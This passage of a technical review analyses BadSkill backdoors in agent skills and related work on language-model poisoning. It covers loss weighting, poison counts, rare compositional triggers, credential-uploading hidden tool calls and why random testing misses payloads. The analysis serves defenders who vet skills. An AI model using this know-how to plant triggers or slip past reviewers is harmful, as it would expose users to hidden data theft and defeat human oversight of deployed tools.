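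A combination of settings can be common among certain users and rare among testers. Zhang and Pei's triggers consist of terms that people in a given group already use, such as the name of a dementia drug in questions from caregivers. A tester who asks general questions would almost never use these terms. A tester who knew the field might soon use them, but Zhang and Pei did not measure how often such a tester's questions would trigger the payload.

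Huang and colleagues suggest that the trigger condition could be a fact about the user's situation, such as the language they write in or the voice assistant they use. They did not test this idea. A user would meet such a condition without choosing any special option, but the backdoor would also be exposed to any tester in the same situation.

In *Hidden Ghost Hand*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) put backdoors in models that operate a phone's screen. The payload runs when the user has a certain kind of goal and the task has reached a certain state, for example after particular earlier steps. Users can meet both conditions in normal use without knowing it. The attack succeeded in up to 99.7% of cases and reduced normal performance by about 1%, but the researchers simulated the users' behavior. BadSkill's classifier receives only the settings from the current request, so it could not use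 such a trigger unless the skill also gave it information about the task.

Finally, the attacker may have some influence over what users ask for. In BadSkill, the attacker designs the skill's settings, and Sui and colleagues assume in their own study that an attacker can indirectly get the trigger into a request. Such influence would allow a rarer trigger, but it could also leave traces in the skill's public material that a reviewer could find.

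Given these replies, the dilemma does not rule out the attack. How much it limits the attack depends on how often a skill's real users and its testers each choose a given combination of settings.

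## The composite training objective

Triggered requests are rare in the classifier's training data, as they are in ordinary use. In the BadSkill training set, 355 of the 5,073 requests (7%) had a trigger. A classifier that labeled every request as ordinary would be right 93% of the time, but the payload would never run.

Tie and colleagues designed their training objective to prevent this. It is a weighted sum of three loss terms, which training minimizes together:

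L = L_cls + 0.5 L_margin + 5 L_poison

The first term is a classification loss like the one in the page-sorting example. The second, the margin term, penalizes scores too close to the boundary between the two categories. The third, the poison term, puts extra weight on triggered examples. The researchers used the coefficients 0.5 and 5 for all eight language models.

They credit this combination with making the backdoor reliable, but their tests support the claim only weakly. The attack success rate (ASR) was 98.5% with the classification term alone and 99.0% with all three terms.

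### What each term measures

The classification term is binary cross-entropy with one addition, a weight *w*⁺ on triggered examples:

L_cls = −(1/*N*) Σ [*w*⁺ *y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

*N* is the number of training examples, *y* is an example's label (1 for triggered, 0 for ordinary) and *p* is the probability the classifier assigns to "triggered". A *w*⁺ of about 13 would give the triggered 7% of examples the same total weight as the other 93%. Tie and colleagues do not give the value they used.

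The margin term works on the score *s*, the difference between the classifier's two logits, which corresponds to *z* in the page-sorting example. The term sets a target on each side of zero, *δ*⁺ for triggered examples and −*δ*⁻ for ordinary ones:

L_margin = average of max(0, *δ*⁺ − *s*) over triggered examples + average of max(0, *δ*⁻ + *s*) over ordinary examples

This is a hinge loss. Each example adds to the loss in proportion to how far its score falls short of the target, and adds nothing once its score reaches the target. Cross-entropy, by contrast, keeps falling by ever smaller amounts as confidence in the correct label rises. The margin leaves room for error, because a small change in a request could push a score of 0.1 to the wrong side of zero but would rarely push a score of 4 that far.

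Tie and colleagues also expect the margin term to help separate triggered requests from near-misses, the hard negatives of the previous section. However, the formula treats near-misses as ordinary examples, so the term affects them more only if their scores lie closer to the boundary.

The poison term is cross-entropy again, but only for triggered examples:

L_poison = *α* × average of −ln *p* over triggered examples, where *α* = min(*α*ₘₐₓ, 1/*r*)

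The poison rate *r* is the share of training examples that carry the trigger. As *r* falls, *α* rises, up to a cap that keeps training stable. At the study's default rate of 7%, *α* was 1/0.07, or about 14.3, so the cap had no effect.

### Three requests worked through

Three requests to the note-cleanup skill show how the terms combine. The scores below are invented, and so are the margins, which the study's table of training settings omits. In this example, both margins are 2 and *w*⁺ is 1.

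| Request | Label | Score *s* | Probability *p* | Cross-entropy | Shortfall from the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered: compact-v3, keep-short | 1 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Near-miss: compact-v2, keep-short | 0 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary: minimal, another heading mode | 0 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier gets all three right, although it is unsure about the near-miss.

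Training processes examples in small batches, which in this study contained 16 requests. Suppose that one batch has the triggered request, the near-miss, and 14 ordinary requests with the same score as the one in the table. The three terms are then:

- **Classification:** (0.20 + 0.47 + 14 × 0.02) / 16 ≈ 0.06
- **Margin:** 0.5/1 + 1.5/15 = 0.6
- **Poison:** 14.3 × 0.20 ≈ 2.9

The three loss terms contribute about 0.06, 0.3 and 14.4 after they are multiplied by their coefficients. The poison term makes up nearly 98% of the loss, and it comes from a single request that the classifier already recognizes with 82% confidence.

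Training adjusts the classifier's weights according to the slope of the loss, which is how quickly the loss falls as a score moves in the right direction. The next table gives the slope for each request, with the coefficients included.

| Request | Right direction | Classification | Margin | Poison | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | Up | 0.011 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 13.5 |
| Near-miss | Down | 0.024 | 0.033 | 0 | 0.057 |
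| Each ordinary request | Down | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |

The margin term more than doubles the slope for the near-miss, as its designers intended, but the slope for the triggered request is still about 240 times as steep. The two requests differ by only one character in the preset name, so a weight change that raises the triggered request's score will tend to raise the near-miss's score too, at least at first.

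The imbalance shrinks as the classifier learns. If the triggered score reached 6, the classifier would be 99.8% confident and the slope would fall to 0.18, about three times the near-miss slope. Further training could then do more to lower the near-miss score.

This example leaves out label smoothing, which replaces the labels 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme targets. Tie and colleagues set the smoothing to 0.05, which under the usual definition makes the target for a triggered example 0.975. With that target, cross-entropy stops raising the score at about 3.7. A margin larger than 3.7 would therefore work against the other terms, but readers can't check whether this happens without knowing the margins.

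### The weight on a triggered example

In a plain average over the training set, each example has a weight of 1/*N*. The poison term averages over the triggered 7% alone, which gives each of those examples a weight of 1/(0.07*N*), or about 14.3 times the usual amount. The term then multiplies this by *α*, which is another factor of 14.3, and by the coefficient 5:

5 × (1/0.07) × 1/(0.07*N*) ≈ 1,020/*N*

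The poison term alone therefore gives a triggered example about 1,020 times the weight that an ordinary example has in the classification term. For the same degree of error, missing one triggered request adds as much to the loss as misfiring on about a thousand ordinary ones.

The formula corrects twice for the rarity of triggered examples. Averaging over them separately would have been enough to balance the two groups, but *α* and the coefficient add further weight, so the 355 triggered requests together outweigh the 4,718 others by about 77 to 1.

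The calculation also shows that the poison term only increases the weight on triggered examples. Both it and the classification term use −ln *p* for these examples, so over the whole training set their sum equals the classification term with 1,020 added to *w*⁺. The three-term objective is therefore a heavily weighted cross-entropy plus a hinge.

The factor varies from batch to batch because Tie and colleagues computed each term on one batch at a time. If batches are random, about 31% contain no triggered request (0.93¹⁶), so the poison term doesn't apply to them. The factor is about 1,140 with one triggered request in the batch and about 570 with two. The average over many batches is around 700. The researchers also capped the overall size of the gradient, the list of slopes for all the weights. A batch with a triggered request therefore can't change the classifier a thousand times as much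 as a batch without one, though the imbalance within the batch remains.

This lopsided weighting need not cause constant misfires if the classifier can use the settings to tell triggered requests from the rest. It can then give high scores to triggered requests and low scores to the others, which makes every term small regardless of its weight.

The weighting matters most for requests that the classifier cannot tell apart. If a typo turns both "compact-v3" and "compact-v2" into "compact-v", the damaged requests look the same but have different labels, so no classifier can get them all right. Triggered requests have a weight of 1,020, so if they make up more than about one in a thousand of this group, the loss is lowest when the classifier gives every request in the group a probability above one half of being triggered.

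Tie and colleagues added typos to both triggered and ordinary training requests, so the training set may well contain such cases. This could partly explain why the payload ran so often on damaged requests in the previous section's tests. They did not repeat those tests with a different weighting, so this explanation is a guess.

### Removing the terms

Tie and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each one contributes. They trained the smallest Qwen classifier with five combinations of the loss terms and tested each version on 396 triggered requests, so one percentage point of ASR is about four requests. The numbers of missed requests in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

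| Terms used | Average ASR | Triggered requests missed | Skills in which they occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 99.0% | 4 | Unit converter 3, note cleanup 1 |
| Classification and margin | 98.0% | 8 | Unit converter 4, summarizer 2, CSV processor 2 |
| Classification and poison | 99.0% | 4 | Unit converter 4 |
| Classification only | 98.5% | 6 | Unit converter 6 |
| Margin and poison | 100.0% | 0 | None |

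Tie and colleagues conclude that the attack depends on both the poisoned labels and how the objective shapes the boundary between the two categories. The average ASR fell without the poison term, and classification alone was less stable on the unit converter. In their view, the results support using all three terms, but they do not claim the full objective is best on every entry in the table.

The results are weaker than this reading suggests. Removing the poison term lost four requests, but removing the margin term as well recovered two of them. Removing only the margin term did not change the average. Leaving out the classification term, which the researchers describe as the main training signal, gave the best result. The classifier trained without that term still learned from ordinary requests, because the margin term covers them.

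The best evidence for the full objective comes from the unit converter, where classification alone missed 6 of 56 triggered requests and the full objective missed 3. The converter's trigger has three conditions, one of them a number, so it may be harder to learn than most. However, the CSV processor's trigger also has three conditions, and classification alone missed none of its triggered requests.

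Differences this small could come from chance. Training starts from random values and processes the examples in random order, so two runs with the same settings can differ by a few requests. The study lists three random seeds, but the ablation gives only one figure for each combination, with no range. The full objective's ASR on the same model is 99.2% in the main results and 99.0% in the ablation.

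The ablation also cannot show whether the margin term separates triggered requests from near-misses, as intended. ASR is measured only on triggered requests, and benign accuracy (BA) was 100% in nearly every reported case, so the margin term could not improve it there.

The BA figures may not include the hard negatives. With classification alone, BA for the unit converter was 97.7%. The researchers say they used the combined test set, which has 52 untriggered requests for that skill, but no whole number out of 52 gives 97.7%. A score of 42 out of 43 does, and the standard test set has 43 ordinary unit-converter requests. For BA, the ablation may therefore have used the standard test set, which leaves out the 16 hard negatives that the researchers had set aside.

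The poison term's design makes the most sense when triggered examples are very scarce, a case the ablation did not test. The ablation used one model and the default poison rate of 7%, at which a batch of 16 contains about one triggered request on average. At 1%, about 85% of batches would contain none, and the extra weight would then be about 50,000 times the usual amount unless the cap on *α* reduced it. Tie and colleagues tried lower poison rates but did not compare losses at those rates.

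The poison term could be essential at such rates, or it could make little difference, since weighting an example more heavily does not show the classifier any new ways of phrasing a request. Repeating the ablation at 1% with several random seeds would help settle the question.

For anyone who vets skills, the 98.5% result matters more than the differences between the rows. It comes from a standard loss that any machine-learning library provides, so the composite objective is not a technical barrier to less skilled attackers.

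### Backdoor objectives that conflict

Training a backdoor with several objectives predates agent skills. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) treated a backdoor as a second task that a model learns alongside its main one. They note that earlier attacks had already added the two losses with fixed coefficients.

In this attack, the attacker slips code into the part of a software library that computes the loss. The victim then trains a model with that library, and the attacker never sees the data or the finished model. The attacker therefore can't test different coefficients to find a good balance between the loss terms, so the code has to choose the coefficients during training.

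It does this by computing a separate gradient for each task, then choosing non-negative coefficients that sum to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible. If one task's gradient is much longer than the other's, that task gets a smaller coefficient, so it can't dominate the training.

One of their models read two-digit numbers from images. One pixel pattern made it add the digits and another made it multiply them, so an image of 73 could produce 73, 10 or 21.

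| How the attack set the coefficients | Ordinary reading | Multiplication | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and fixed | 94.5% | 94.0% | 93.1% |
| Chosen during training | 96.0% | 95.5% | 95.2% |

The paper's table shows gains of 1.4 to 2.0 percentage points, about half the improvement of at least 3% that its text appears to claim.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also dealt with rare examples. They trained a model that counted faces in photographs to identify four particular people when a trigger was present. More than 22,000 training images showed none of the four, so they divided each image's loss by the number of images with the same label. The first of BadSkill's two corrections for rarity does the same. The model identified the four people with 62% accuracy.

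The number-reading model's main task conflicts with its backdoor, because the model must answer 73 for an image of 73 but 10 or 21 for the same image with a few pixels changed. The BadSkill classifier only detects the trigger, so it has no main task that could suffer. All three of its loss terms fall when scores for triggered inputs rise and scores for ordinary inputs drop. With so little conflict, it is not surprising that removing a term had little effect.

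An extra term can make a large difference when the objectives do conflict. Kurita and colleagues studied attackers who publish a backdoored language model that victims then train further on their own data, a step called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can erase the backdoor. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty to the backdoor loss L_P:

L_P + *λ* max(0, −∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

L_FT is the loss the victim will minimize, and ∇ is the gradient of a loss. If the product of the two gradients is negative, a small step that helps the victim's task also weakens the backdoor. The penalty steers the attacker's training away from weights where this happens.

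The penalty was unnecessary for their film-review backdoor in three of four settings, because the trigger word worked every time without it. In the fourth, the attacker prepared the model with reviews from IMDb and the victim fine-tuned it on a different collection. There, the penalty raised the success rate from 14.5% to 99.8% and accuracy on ordinary reviews from 83.1% to 92.7%. BadSkill's attacker doesn't have to plan for fine-tuning by the victim, since the skill runs the classifier exactly as its author shipped it.

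Extra training can also help when triggers are hard to tell apart. In *AgentRAE*, Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put backdoors in models that operate a phone from screenshots. The triggers were app icons in notifications, and each icon triggered a different action. For example, TikTok's icon made the agent declare its task complete, and Facebook's made it return to the home screen. The icons take up a tiny part of the screen, and notifications otherwise look much alike.

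Simply mixing triggered screenshots into the training data gave average success rates between 36.6% and 82.4% on four agents. The researchers' own method has two stages. The first uses a contrastive loss, which makes the model's internal representations similar for screenshots with the same icon and different for those with different icons. The second minimizes a weighted sum of the losses on clean and triggered screenshots. This method gave averages between 90.2% and 95.9%, while accuracy on ordinary actions was 0.1 to 3.6 points lower than in the clean agents. The researchers also built the training data differently for this method, so the new losses may not account for the whole gain.

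BadSkill's parser gives the classifier a short list of named values, which are much easier to classify than a screenshot. This is another reason to expect extra loss terms to help less.

### Composite objectives and composite triggers

Some papers use "composite" for a kind of trigger, which the previous section called compositional. The finished model checks for this trigger whenever it runs. A composite objective, by contrast, is a sum of loss terms that exists only during training and does not ship with the skill. A reviewer can therefore look for the trigger's effects by testing the skill, but would have no direct way to find out which losses the author used.

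The phone backdoors that Cheng and colleagues built have both. Besides the two-part triggers described earlier, they have an objective that is a sum of two terms:

L = *λ* L_max + (1 − *λ*) L_min

L_min trains the model on which action to take, with or without a trigger. L_max is a contrastive loss that separates the model's internal representations of clean examples and examples with different triggers.

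When the researchers left out the contrastive term, the model took the attacker's action in 99.9% of triggered cases, compared with 100% for the full method. Its accuracy on ordinary actions fell from 76.4% to 74.4%, so the term had more effect on normal work than on the attack.

Attack rates at four intermediate values of *λ* ranged from 92.2% to 99.8% with no steady trend, so small differences in this experiment also mean little. The table lists the full method as *λ* = 1, which is probably a mistake, because that value would remove the only term that teaches the model what to do.

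Composite triggers and composite training objectives can each be used without the other. Cheng and colleagues' composite triggers worked almost perfectly without the contrastive term, and BadSkill's worked nearly as well with the classification term alone. Kurita and colleagues used a two-part objective with single rare words as triggers.

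## Poison rate and what it does for an attacker

Tie and colleagues set the poison rate, the share of training examples that carry the trigger, at 7% in their main experiments. They also trained each of the eight models at rates from 1% to 20%. The attack success rate (ASR) rose steeply between poison rates of 1% and 3%, reaching 91.7% at 3%, and leveled off at around 7%. Tie and colleagues conclude that the attack needs few poisoned examples and that these can therefore stay inconspicuous in the data. The results support the first conclusion, but the second matters only if someone other than the attacker looks at the data, which doesn't happen in BadSkill.

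### From rates to counts

If the training set had 5,073 examples at every rate, the rates correspond to these numbers:

| Poison rate | Triggered examples | Average for each of the eight triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51 | 6 |
| 3% | 152 | 19 |
| 7% (default) | 355 | 44 |
| 20% | 1,015 | 127 |

The study doesn't state whether the total number of examples stayed the same. If the researchers kept the 4,718 ordinary examples and varied only the triggered ones, 3% would be about 146 examples, nearly the same number. The examples are also less varied than you might expect from their number, because some are automatically altered copies of others.

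The poison rate also depends on which ordinary examples count toward the total. In BadSkill, 1,680 of the 5,073 examples are requests to the five control skills. The 26 triggered examples for note cleanup make up 0.5% of the whole set but 7.9% of the examples for that skill. The 83 triggered examples for the text formatter make up 15.7% of the examples for that skill. An attacker publishing only one skill could leave out the other skills' examples, which would raise the rate without adding any triggered requests.

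The researchers tested these classifiers on 348 triggered requests, so an ASR of 91.7% means that about 29 did not run the payload. They left out the 48 requests with unfamiliar phrasings included in the main results of 97.5% to 99.5%. Those phrasings would probably have been hardest at low rates, because 19 training examples of a trigger cover few ways of asking for it. The researchers don't name the model that reached 91.7%, and they show results for individual models only as curves on a graph, all with much the same shape.

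The number of triggered examples fell along with their share, so the experiment can't show which of the two matters. The extra weight that the poison term gives each triggered example also changed with the rate.

### Who could notice the poisoned examples

A lower poison rate helps an attacker who poisons somebody else's dataset, because the owner is less likely to notice the poisoned examples. Suppose the owner reads 100 examples chosen at random and would recognize a poisoned one on sight. The chance that the sample contains no poisoned examples is less than 0.1% at a poison rate of 7%, about 5% at 3%, and 37% at 1%.

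In BadSkill, the attacker writes the training data, trains the model and ships only the weights. The weights are the same size whether the poison rate was 1% or 20%, and they contain no list of the training examples. Reviewers and users can't count the poisoned examples, so a low rate doesn't help hide the backdoor from them. A low rate also saves the attacker little work, because a script can generate the examples and training the smallest classifier took about nine minutes on one graphics processor. The attacker can therefore use whichever rate works best.

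A marketplace could ask authors to submit their training data. A low poison rate might then help an attacker, but leaving the triggered examples out of the submission would be easier. To detect the omission, a reviewer would have to train a model on the submitted data and compare it with the one in the skill.

The poison rate can affect the finished model in ways a tester could notice. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that a high rate can shift a model's predictions toward the attacker's chosen category.

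Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, measured a similar effect in language models that run agents. Their backdoored models work normally until the system date reaches a chosen year, then add a hidden tool call that uploads the user's credentials. As in BadSkill, the attacker trains and publishes the model. Of the 36 working backdoors trained with no more poisoned examples than ordinary ones, 31 misfired on at most 2% of ordinary requests. Of the 27 trained with a majority of poisoned examples, only 7 misfired that rarely.

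An attacker who publishes a model therefore has a reason to avoid very high poison rates. BadSkill's experiments used much lower rates, with at least four ordinary examples for every triggered one, and benign accuracy (BA) stayed above 87% throughout.

### Share or number

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Larger models trained on more text, so a fixed number of poisoned documents made up a smaller share of it.

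With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack worked as well at a poison rate more than twenty times lower. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success rate. In these settings, adding clean examples did not make a fixed set of poisoned ones harmless.

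The figure of 250 does not carry over to BadSkill, for several reasons:

- **Training stage.** The 250-document result comes from pretraining, in which a model learns language from scratch. BadSkill's attacker starts with a finished language model and leaves half or more of its layers unchanged.
- **Behavior.** Producing gibberish after one fixed phrase is a different task from deciding whether a short list of settings matches a combination.
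- **Control.** Souly and colleagues' attacker supplies only some of the training data. BadSkill's attacker also chooses the ordinary examples, the hard negatives and the loss.

BadSkill's classifiers needed fewer triggered examples. About 152 were enough for a 91.7% attack success rate across eight different triggers. Tie and colleagues did not hold the number of triggered examples fixed while adding ordinary ones, so nobody knows whether that number also matters more for these classifiers than the triggered share of the training data.

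Pallakonda and colleagues varied the number and the share of poisoned examples separately in 161 training runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 90%, even when these examples made up almost half of the training set. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. They conclude that the number of poisoned examples determines the outcome, and they found no steady trend when they grouped the runs by share.

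In their own table, the proportion of successful runs does rise with the share of poisoned examples, from 0% when the share is below 15% to 100% when it is above 65%. It dips once, from 22 of 48 runs to 6 of 17, which could easily be chance. Some rise is likely even if only the number of poisoned examples matters, because runs with more of them tend to have a higher share. The better evidence for their conclusion is that no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded.

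*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result for an attack that extracts private training data. With 100 poisoned examples, the attack recovered about as much from a model trained on 10,000 examples as from one trained on 2,500.

The pattern is less clear for agents whose pretraining data contained the poison. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make a command-line agent download and run an attacker's script. After pretraining, they trained the models on clean data to follow instructions and use tools. For each prompt, they counted the attack as successful if the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts.

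With 250 poisoned documents, the attack success rate was 0% at all three model sizes. With 50,000 documents and a rare string as the trigger, it was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. These results fit neither a fixed number of poisoned documents nor a fixed share of the training data, but each comes from a single training run and chance may have affected it a lot.

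The form of the poisoned documents mattered too. The researchers also used an ordinary-looking trigger, a file path containing the word "anthropic", and poisoned 0.1% of the training text. On the largest model, documents that stated the trigger rule in prose gave an average attack success rate of 92.7%, while sample conversations that demonstrated it gave 3.2%. A safe limit on the number of poisoned examples would therefore have to account for the behavior, the form of the examples and any later training.

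### An honest author with a poisoned source

A skill's author may be honest but train on a public dataset that someone else has poisoned. The attacker then has to hide the poisoned examples from the author, so a low poison rate is useful again. Poisoning a public dataset can be cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate of about $60 to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images. The attacker changes what later users download from the web addresses listed in the dataset.

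A small amount of poison is enough for some attacks but not for others. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) studied backdoors spread through poisoned benchmark data. On one task, 100 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 99% in two attack scenarios, but in three others the ASR stayed below 8% even at twice that rate of poisoning.

The author would have trouble noticing the backdoor during training. Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models on the same numbers of poisoned and ordinary examples, changing only the random seed. The final losses differed by less than 0.007, but the attack success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

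Testing a suspicious batch of data by training a model on it alone can also miss a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that contained the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second model trained on them alone never answered in German. A model trained on those lists plus 100,000 others, made without the German instruction for prompts without the name, answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

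Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model could not tell the name's effect from the number task's until the clean lists let it attribute the German to the name. An author who tested the 5,000 lists alone would have found nothing wrong, and then created the backdoor by adding clean data. The effect still required a minimum number of poisoned examples.

The author could also start from a compromised model. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived three stages of clean training, so further training can't be relied on to remove one. However, their models still wrote commands after that training. If the author turned such a model into a two-way classifier, as in BadSkill, it could no longer write the attacker's command. A backdoor could then only change how the model classifies its inputs, as in Kurita and colleagues' film-review models.

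If an honest author unknowingly bundles a backdoored model, the skill's code has no hidden payload branch, so the harm depends on what the skill does with the model's wrong answer. A skill that picks out customer complaints might miss some, while one whose model writes commands could run something harmful. Checking the author's identity or record wouldn't prevent either, because the author doesn't know about the backdoor.

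## Preserved accuracy on ordinary requests

Someone who installs a skill never sees its training data, but they can try the skill on ordinary requests first. Tie and colleagues report results for the BadSkill classifiers across eight models and five skills. Accuracy on ordinary requests, called benign accuracy (BA), was never below 95.8%, and it was 100% in 21 of the 40 model-skill combinations.

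They conclude that BA on its own is a weak signal for screening skills. That is right for detecting the trigger, because BA counts only untriggered requests. But whenever BA falls below 100%, the payload has run on an ordinary request, and a tester who records what the skill does could notice that.

### The chance of hitting the trigger

If a tester picks the settings for each request at random, and a fraction *q* of such requests activates the trigger, the chance that at least one of *n* tests activates it is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The table gives the results for three kinds of trigger.

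| Settings in the trigger | Requests that meet it | Chance of a hit in 500 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, with 20 values each | 1 in 400 | 71% | About 1,200 |
| Three, with 20 values each | 1 in 8,000 | 6% | About 24,000 |
| Two with 20 values each, and a whole number from 1 to 10,000 | 1 in 4 million | 0.01% | About 12 million |

The last row resembles BadSkill's unit converter, whose trigger includes the number 1729. A free-form field, such as a number or text, has no fixed list of values, so the chance of hitting the trigger depends on the range the tester chooses. Including decimals would lower that chance further, and using only round numbers would reduce it to zero.

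The calculation assumes that the tester knows every possible value, picks each with equal probability and independently of the others, and would notice the payload. It also assumes that the payload always runs when the trigger is present, but an attack success rate of 95% would lower the 71% in the first row only to 70%.

Choosing every value with equal probability matters much more. If testers leave each setting at its default 90% of the time and divide the rest evenly among the other 19 values, the 71% chance of hitting the trigger falls to 1.4%, provided that neither trigger value is a default. Testing all 400 combinations once would certainly include the trigger, but only if the tester has a complete list of values. The skill's parser may accept a value that the documentation leaves out.

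Attackers can also measure how rare a possible trigger is. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) compared how often candidate words occurred in three collections of conversations before choosing "dormant" as its trigger.

Random sampling can easily miss a trigger that depends on the content and tone of free text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model with a backdoor that responds to an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 short texts at random, hoping it would reproduce its trigger. Only one text related to the backdoor, a plain question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have triggered the payload.

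*What the Model Cannot See* (2026) reports that checks of a backdoored model's output failed to detect the backdoor when the auditor didn't know the trigger, but direct queries containing the trigger exposed it.

Cryptography can make the search for a trigger practically impossible. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) calls a backdoor black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one by querying it. Digital signatures make such backdoors possible for any class of model, according to *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026). Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, so a tester without the key has practically no chance of finding an input that activates the backdoor.

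A summarizer with 400 combinations of settings has no such protection. A skill with a free-form field could have it, but BadSkill's victims write their own requests and couldn't produce a valid signature either, so the attacker would need some way to insert one.

### BadSkill's results by model and skill

Tie and colleagues give BA for five of the eight skills with triggers. The last row shows how many untriggered requests they had for each skill.

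| Model | Note cleanup | Summarizer | Unit converter | CSV processor | Email drafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 95.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 97.9% | 98.3% | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.9% | 96.6% | 98.1% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.9% | 100% | 98.1% | 98.5% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 97.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
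| InternLM2.5-1.8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 97.9% | 100% | 98.1% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| *Untriggered requests* | *48* | *58* | *52* | *66* | *37* |

The clean versions of these skills all had a BA of 100%, as expected for skills with no payload. The largest drop was therefore 4.2 percentage points, for note cleanup on the smallest Qwen model.

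Each of these figures covers only the requests to one skill, according to an appendix to the paper. The caption of the original table gives the full pool of 571 untriggered requests instead, which can't be right because no whole number out of 571 gives 96.6%, 98.3% or 98.5%. The percentages do match the counts for individual skills. For example, 95.8% is 46 out of 48 and 98.5% is 65 out of 66. If the caption were right, 95.8% would mean 24 misfires, but the classifier had only two.

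By the per-skill counts, the eight classifiers misfired 22 times in 2,088 tests, or about 1%. Seven misfired once each on the CSV processor, possibly on the same request, but the study doesn't list the misfires. The table leaves out 310 of the 571 requests, which went to the control skills and the other three skills with triggers.

A BA of 100% on 37 requests is weak evidence that a classifier never misfires. The email drafter had no misfires, but its true misfire rate could still be as high as 8% at the 95% confidence limit. All eight classifiers passed, but they were tested on the same 37 requests, so their results don't count as 296 independent tests.

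BA stayed above 87% in the experiments with different poison rates, which Tie and colleagues see as a sign that normal behavior survives. A BA near 87% would still be a serious problem for an attacker, because the payload would run on about one ordinary request in eight, and a tester recording side effects would have a 95% chance of seeing it within 22 requests. These experiments also left out the 16 hard negatives set aside for testing.

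### How soon a misfire would show

If a skill misfires on one in 48 ordinary requests, the chance of at least one misfire in 100 uses is 88% (1 − (47/48)¹⁰⁰), which is probably too high for an attacker who wants the payload to stay hidden. But the estimate is rough, because one misfire in 48 tests is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.05% to 11%. At 0.05%, the chance of at least one misfire in 100 uses would be only 5%.

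The test requests may also be harder than those in normal use. Tie and colleagues don't report how many of the misfires were on hard negatives. The test for note cleanup had only one labeled hard negative, so at least one of the smallest Qwen classifier's two misfires there must have been on another request. That request could still have been a near-miss, since the ordinary test requests probably include some.

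Near-misses should be less common in normal use. If the trigger uses two settings, each with 20 equally likely values, 9.5% of requests match exactly one of them. If a classifier misfired on 2% of those requests and on no others, its overall misfire rate would be 0.19%. The chance of at least one misfire would then be 17% in 100 uses and 61% in 500.

A classifier that had learned the preset-only shortcut would be much easier to catch. With 20 equally likely presets, it would run the payload on one request in 20, so 59 random tests would have a 95% chance of revealing it.

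An ordinary accuracy test can miss a backdoor even when it misfires very often on inputs that contain only part of its trigger. Huang and colleagues measured accuracy and misfires separately in models that label the emotion in a sentence. With 1% poisoned examples, one model with 30 billion parameters labeled 93.6% of clean sentences correctly, compared with 92.5% for the version without a backdoor. Yet when a sentence contained only one of the two trigger words, the model wrongly gave the attacker's label 39.4% of the time. At a poison rate of 3%, this fell to 0.2%. The 1% version was a poor backdoor, with an attack success rate of 51%, but a buyer could not have detected it from its accuracy on clean sentences.

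In BadSkill, spelling mistakes sometimes increased the number of misfires and sometimes reduced it. Heavy typos caused more misfires on the unit converter, but on note cleanup, deleting characters removed both of the smallest Qwen classifier's misfires. Adding some misspelled requests to a test takes little effort, but a skill that passes them could still misfire on correctly spelled ones.

The misfire rate for this classifier is also uncertain because two results for the same model and objective differ. The version with all three loss terms had a BA of 100% on all five skills in the ablation, but the main table lists five misfires.

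Different test requests could explain part of this. The ablation's BA figures probably come from the standard test set. If so, they leave out 37 of the 261 untriggered requests to these skills, including 11 hard negatives. If the test requests had been the only difference, all five misfires would have fallen on those 37 requests, a rate of 14%, with none on the other 224.

But something else probably changed between the two tables, because the payload for note cleanup ran on all 42 triggered requests in the main results and on 41 of 42 in the ablation. The tables may therefore describe separate training runs, and showing which result is typical would require measuring BA over several runs.

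### Good work with a hidden action

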